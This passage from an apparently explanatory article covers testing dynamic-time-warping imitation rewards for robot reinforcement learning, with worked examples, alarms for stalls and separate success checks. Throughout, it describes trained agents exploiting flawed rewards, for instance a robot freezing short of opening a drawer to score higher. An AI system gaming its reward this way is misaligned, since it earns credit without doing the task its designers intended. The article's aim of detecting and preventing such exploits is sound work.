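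The complete trajectories have to be new recordings. A copy of the demonstration would match it perfectly and get the best possible DTW reward, so we would learn nothing from the test. A hand-written controller can produce the new trajectories in simulation, and a person can steer the arm to record them on a real robot.

The incomplete trajectories can be edited videos, even if the edits make the robot jump between positions. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) learns rewards from preferences over imagined trajectories and argues that these preferences can be useful even when the trajectories are physically implausible. If an impossible trajectory scores too high, the designer should check whether the agent could do something similar. Edited videos can also miss real failures, so a few recordings of real failures are worth adding. Liang and colleagues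 note that a rewound video differs from a real setback, such as a dropped object, which unfolds forwards in time.

The program should use the same reward code, discount factor and episode length as in training. *Reward (Mis)design* left out discounting because its purpose was to judge whether each reward described the task correctly. Muslimani and colleagues instead treat the reward and discount factor as a pair, since together they determine which trajectory has the higher return. Predicting what an agent will learn requires both. According to CRAN, the R function *dtw* defaults to the symmetric2 step pattern, which counts diagonal steps twice. If training uses the plain recursion, a program that uses this default would test the wrong reward.

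### The pass rule

The reward passes if the worst complete trajectory outscores the best incomplete one by more than noise in the frame distance could cause.

*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) uses a similar criterion. It calls a reward order-preserving if successful trajectories have higher returns than unsuccessful ones, and checks this without retraining an agent. The rule here adds a margin for noise.

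Muslimani and colleagues' Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how closely a person's ranking of trajectories matches the ranking implied by the reward and discount factor. It ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. In a study with 11 practitioners, their success rate at choosing rewards that trained good policies was 41% higher when they had access to the coefficient.

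A high coefficient can hide an exploit, though. Suppose a designer compares each of 3 complete trajectories with each of 40 incomplete ones, for 120 pairs. If one stall scores higher than all three complete trajectories and every other pair is in the right order, the coefficient is (117 − 3)/120 = 0.95. An agent that maximises the reward would still prefer the stall. The coefficient is useful for comparing candidate rewards, but the pass rule is better for catching exploits.

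The rule can also reject a usable reward. If a stall scores higher than only the slow complete trajectory, finishing quickly may still score highest, and the designer has to judge whether the agent can finish that quickly.

To measure the noise, the designer can record the same behaviour several times and compare the total scores. Errors that vary independently from frame to frame partly cancel, so an error of 0.005 per frame adds up to about 0.06 over 125 frames. If every frame is off by 0.005 in the same direction, perhaps because the lighting has changed, the total is off by about 0.6.

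A reward that passes these tests can still fail in training, because the agent may find an exploit that the designer didn't think of. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) filters candidate rewards by how well they agree with known preferences. It notes that there is no proof that better agreement leads to better agents after training, and that the filter probably contributed little to the paper's results.

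### A reward that fails

The numbers in this example are invented. A robot has 125 steps to open a drawer, and the demonstration has 45 frames. The drawer is open in the last ten frames, which all look alike.

The complete trajectory keeps an even pace. Its arm never looks exactly like the demonstrator's, so each of its 125 frames differs by 0.02 from its paired frame, for a total cost of 2.5.

The best incomplete trajectory follows the demonstration to frame 35, just before the drawer opens, and freezes there. Its images come from the demonstration, so they match exactly up to that point. Each of the ten missing frames is 0.15 from frame 35, for a total distance of 1.5. The frozen trajectory scores higher by 1.0, so the reward fails.

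Before changing the reward, the designer should check whether an agent could match a frame that well. If the frozen trajectory used the robot's own images, with the usual mismatch of 0.02, its cost would be 115 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.15 = 3.8 and the reward would pass. The frozen trajectory ties with the successful one when its mismatch while frozen is about 0.009. The risk is therefore that an agent finds poses that match more than twice as well as those of a normal successful run. Recordings of the robot can show whether such poses exist.

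If they do, the reward needs to change. The table shows the margin by which the complete trajectory wins or loses after each change. The window follows the stretched diagonal, and the agent receives the bonus once for each new demonstration frame it reaches.

| Change | Complete | Frozen | Margin | Margin at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Better frame distance, usual mismatch of 0.01 | −1.25 | −1.5 | +0.25 | −0.3 |
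| Window of 3 demonstration frames either side | −2.5 | −3.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Window of 5 demonstration frames either side | −2.5 | −2.25 | −0.25 | −0.7 |
| Bonus of 0.2 per new frame reached | +6.5 | +5.5 | +1.0 | −0.3 |

The better frame distance, the narrower window and the bonus each reverse the result when there is no discounting. If the noise can reach 0.6, only the bonus leaves a large enough margin. At γ = 0.99, none of the changes is enough by itself, because the penalty for the missing frames comes last and is discounted most. Combining the better distance, the narrower window and the bonus gives a margin of about +0.9.

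The windowed reward also has to pass the test with the slow trajectory. Suppose a robot waits for 25 steps, then finishes exactly at the end. It is more than three demonstration frames behind the diagonal for about 80 steps, so the window pairs the robot's frames at those steps with the wrong part of the video. Even if each wrong pairing adds only 0.01, the total cost rises from 2.5 to 3.3. The frozen trajectory has a cost of 3.0, so the reward again fails by ranking it above the slow one.

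### Standing still as a baseline

*Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (2022) is an early example of one of these comparisons, although it used DTW only to evaluate agents. A person carried Solo 8, a small four-legged robot, through four motions by hand while a motion capture system recorded the movement of its body. Each motion had 20 recordings of 60 to 130 frames each.

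The paper's method, WASABI, trains a network to distinguish the robot's motion from the demonstrator's and turns the network's output into a reward. The researchers compared it with a variant that trains the network with a least-squares loss. They also reported the DTW distance of a robot that simply stands still:

| Motion | WASABI | Least-squares variant | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | 131.7 | 155.3 | 216.4 |
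| Wave | 247.3 | 230.9 | 460.2 |
| Stand up on hind legs | 351.1 | 678.2 | 494.4 |
| Backflip | 477.4 | 813.8 | 877.7 |

The least-squares variant failed to learn the last two motions. On the backflip, its DTW distance was still 7% lower than that of standing still, so beating this baseline doesn't prove success. On the stand-up task, its distance was 37% higher than the baseline. If the reward had been based on this distance, the robot would have received more reward for standing still than for following that policy.

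According to the paper, its distances aren't comparable across tasks, so these numbers would be hard to interpret without the baseline. A distance of 351 means little until the reader knows that doing nothing gives 494.

Each figure for a trained policy is the average distance between 20 of its trajectories and the 20 recordings. The program used an asymmetric step pattern, which lets some frames go unpaired. It also used open-ended matching, which, according to RDocumentation, aligns all of one sequence, the query, with only a leading part of the other. The researchers needed open-ended matching because the motions were shifted in time.

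The paper's formula lists the robot's trajectory first, which is the query's position in the software. If the robot's trajectory was the query, the distance includes no penalty for a missing ending. In the drawer example, the frozen trajectory would have a distance of 0 instead of 1.5. That risk is smaller when the agent has trained on a different reward, but a designer shouldn't copy the settings into a training reward. The paper cautions that the right warping procedure may depend on the task.

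### Reading the alignment during training

During training, the program already computes an alignment for every episode, and the designer can save it. A long run of agent frames matched to one demonstration frame suggests a stall, while many demonstration frames matched to one agent frame suggest a skip.

How many steps in a row an agent can spend on one frame before it should raise an alarm depends on the video. In the drawer example, an agent moving at an even pace spends about three steps on each demonstration frame. In the sped-up videos of Huey and colleagues, a correct agent needs five to ten steps per frame, so a fixed limit of five would raise an alarm in almost every good episode. A better limit would be based on the complete trajectories in the test set, because their alignments show how long a successful agent stays on each frame.

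The alignment can also disguise a stall. In the drawer example, the robot stands still for about the last 29 steps. If its frozen pose differs even slightly from frame 35, leaving frame 35 ten steps before the end and advancing one demonstration frame per step gives a lower total distance than staying on frame 35 until the last step and pairing that step with all ten missing frames. The path then looks like steady progress, although the robot hasn't moved.

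The distances reveal it, because those last ten pairs each have a distance of 0.15 instead of the usual 0.02. The designer should therefore plot the distance along the path as well as the path itself. The distance plot also helps with skips, since the alignment can divide the missing frames between the agent frames before and after the gap.

Another option is to measure movement directly. *RoboSTAR* (2026), which generates sign language for humanoid robots, reports DTW error and a "freeze-tail" rate, the share of sequences that end with a motionless stretch lasting at least a quarter of the sequence. This test would narrowly miss the frozen drawer robot, which is motionless for 28 of its 124 transitions (23%). It would also count a robot as frozen if it opened the drawer early and then correctly held still. A useful stall alarm has to check both how long the agent stays still and where in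 the task it stopped.

Alarms can also use a separate estimate of progress. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a general-purpose reward model to decide when a person should take over from a robot. It checks a short and a long window of recent progress estimates for drops and plateaus, using the rank correlation between progress and time. This correlation is undefined when all the estimates in a window are equal, so a program needs a special rule for that case. *Robometer* (2026) similarly detects failures in which a robot stalls, oscillates or stops too early. The demonstration index from a DTW alignment can't replace a separate progress estimate, because it reaches the last frame whatever the agent does.

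### False alarms

Some pauses are part of the task. If a demonstrator waits for a door to unlock, the agent should wait too. When the video shows the whole wait, the agent's frames can spread over the video's identical frames, so no long run of them matches a single video frame. If the video cuts the wait short, a correct agent produces such a run, just as a stalled agent does.

Pauses in the video cause the opposite error. Huey and colleagues show a demonstration of Stick-push with long pauses before the robot picks up the tool. If an agent doesn't pause, one of its frames may be paired with dozens of demonstration frames, which looks like a skip. The distances between these paired frames are small because the demonstration frames all show nearly the same state. In a real skip, at least some of the distances are large, provided the vision model detects the missing step.

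A robot may also recover after being stuck for a while. *Event2Reward* (2026) describes a robot that had to put several objects into a box. It repeatedly failed to grasp a fork and made no progress for 26.4 seconds, but all the objects were in the box at the end. Stopping the episode early would have removed a success from the training data.

In other settings, giving a stalled policy more time rarely helps. *CoachSI* (2026) studied pretrained robot policies on long household tasks in simulation. After a stall, 97% of continuations made no further progress within 320 steps. Replacing the overall instruction with one for the next step made the policies 4.6 times as likely to complete the next subgoal, so they often had the skill they needed. These policies followed written instructions and weren't trained on DTW rewards, so the 97% figure isn't an estimate for a DTW agent.

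The designer should therefore look at the episode when an alarm goes off, rather than let the alarm end it automatically. If stalls become more common as the average reward rises, the agent is probably learning to stall. If they become rarer, the agent is more likely to be struggling with a hard step.

### Judging success separately

To tell whether the agent is learning the task, the designer needs a measure of success that isn't part of the reward. On Meta-World, Huey and colleagues used the simulator's success signal and tested each policy every 10,000 steps.

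A DTW score can't serve as the evaluation for an agent trained on DTW, because training favours any behaviour that raises the score, even for the wrong reason. For example, evaluating the stalled Lever-pull agent with the same DTW distance would have repeated the reward's error. *Reward (Mis)design* relates this problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

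DTW can understate error even when no agent has trained on it. *MaDiS* (2026), a system that generates sign language, warns that DTW error may be too optimistic because it reports the smallest distance over all alignments. However, *Meaningful Pose-Based Sign Language Evaluation* (2025) found that carefully tuned DTW distances were among the measures that agreed best with native signers. That study didn't train a system to lower any of the metrics it compared, so its results support using DTW for evaluation only where the system hasn't learned to exploit it.

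The designer still needs to record the DTW reward, because comparing it with success shows what has gone wrong. If a failed agent's discounted return is higher than that of the complete trajectories from the test set, the reward is at fault. If it is lower, the reward ranks this failure correctly and the agent may just need better exploration or more training. *Reward (Mis)design* similarly criticises many driving papers for reporting other performance measures but not the return, which made it hard to tell a poor reward from poor optimisation.

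*Reward (Mis)design* also suggests a test for a suspected loophole. The designer takes the bad episode, changes as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour, and scores both versions. For a stalled agent, the designer could keep everything up to the stall and add a recording of the robot finishing from there. If the original scores higher, the reward probably encourages the stall. The designer can then add the pair to the test set to check that the next version of the reward scores the corrected episode higher.

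On a real robot without a success signal, the simplest way to measure success is to have a person watch a random sample of episodes. A learned judge takes less human effort but also needs testing. Researchers often test these judges by checking whether their scores rise over successful videos, as *TimeRewarder* does with 100 held-out expert videos. Liang and colleagues object that any score that rises with time can pass this test, so they include a control that ignores the video and outputs only the elapsed time.

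Their benchmark also measures false credit, the share of failed episodes that score at least as high as the median completed episode of the same task. They calculated it for failures in which the robot moved correctly without achieving the required effect, or used the wrong object, destination or order. The share was at least half for three of the 27 judges they tested. Before relying on a judge to evaluate an agent, a designer can run the same check on the complete and incomplete trajectories in the test set.
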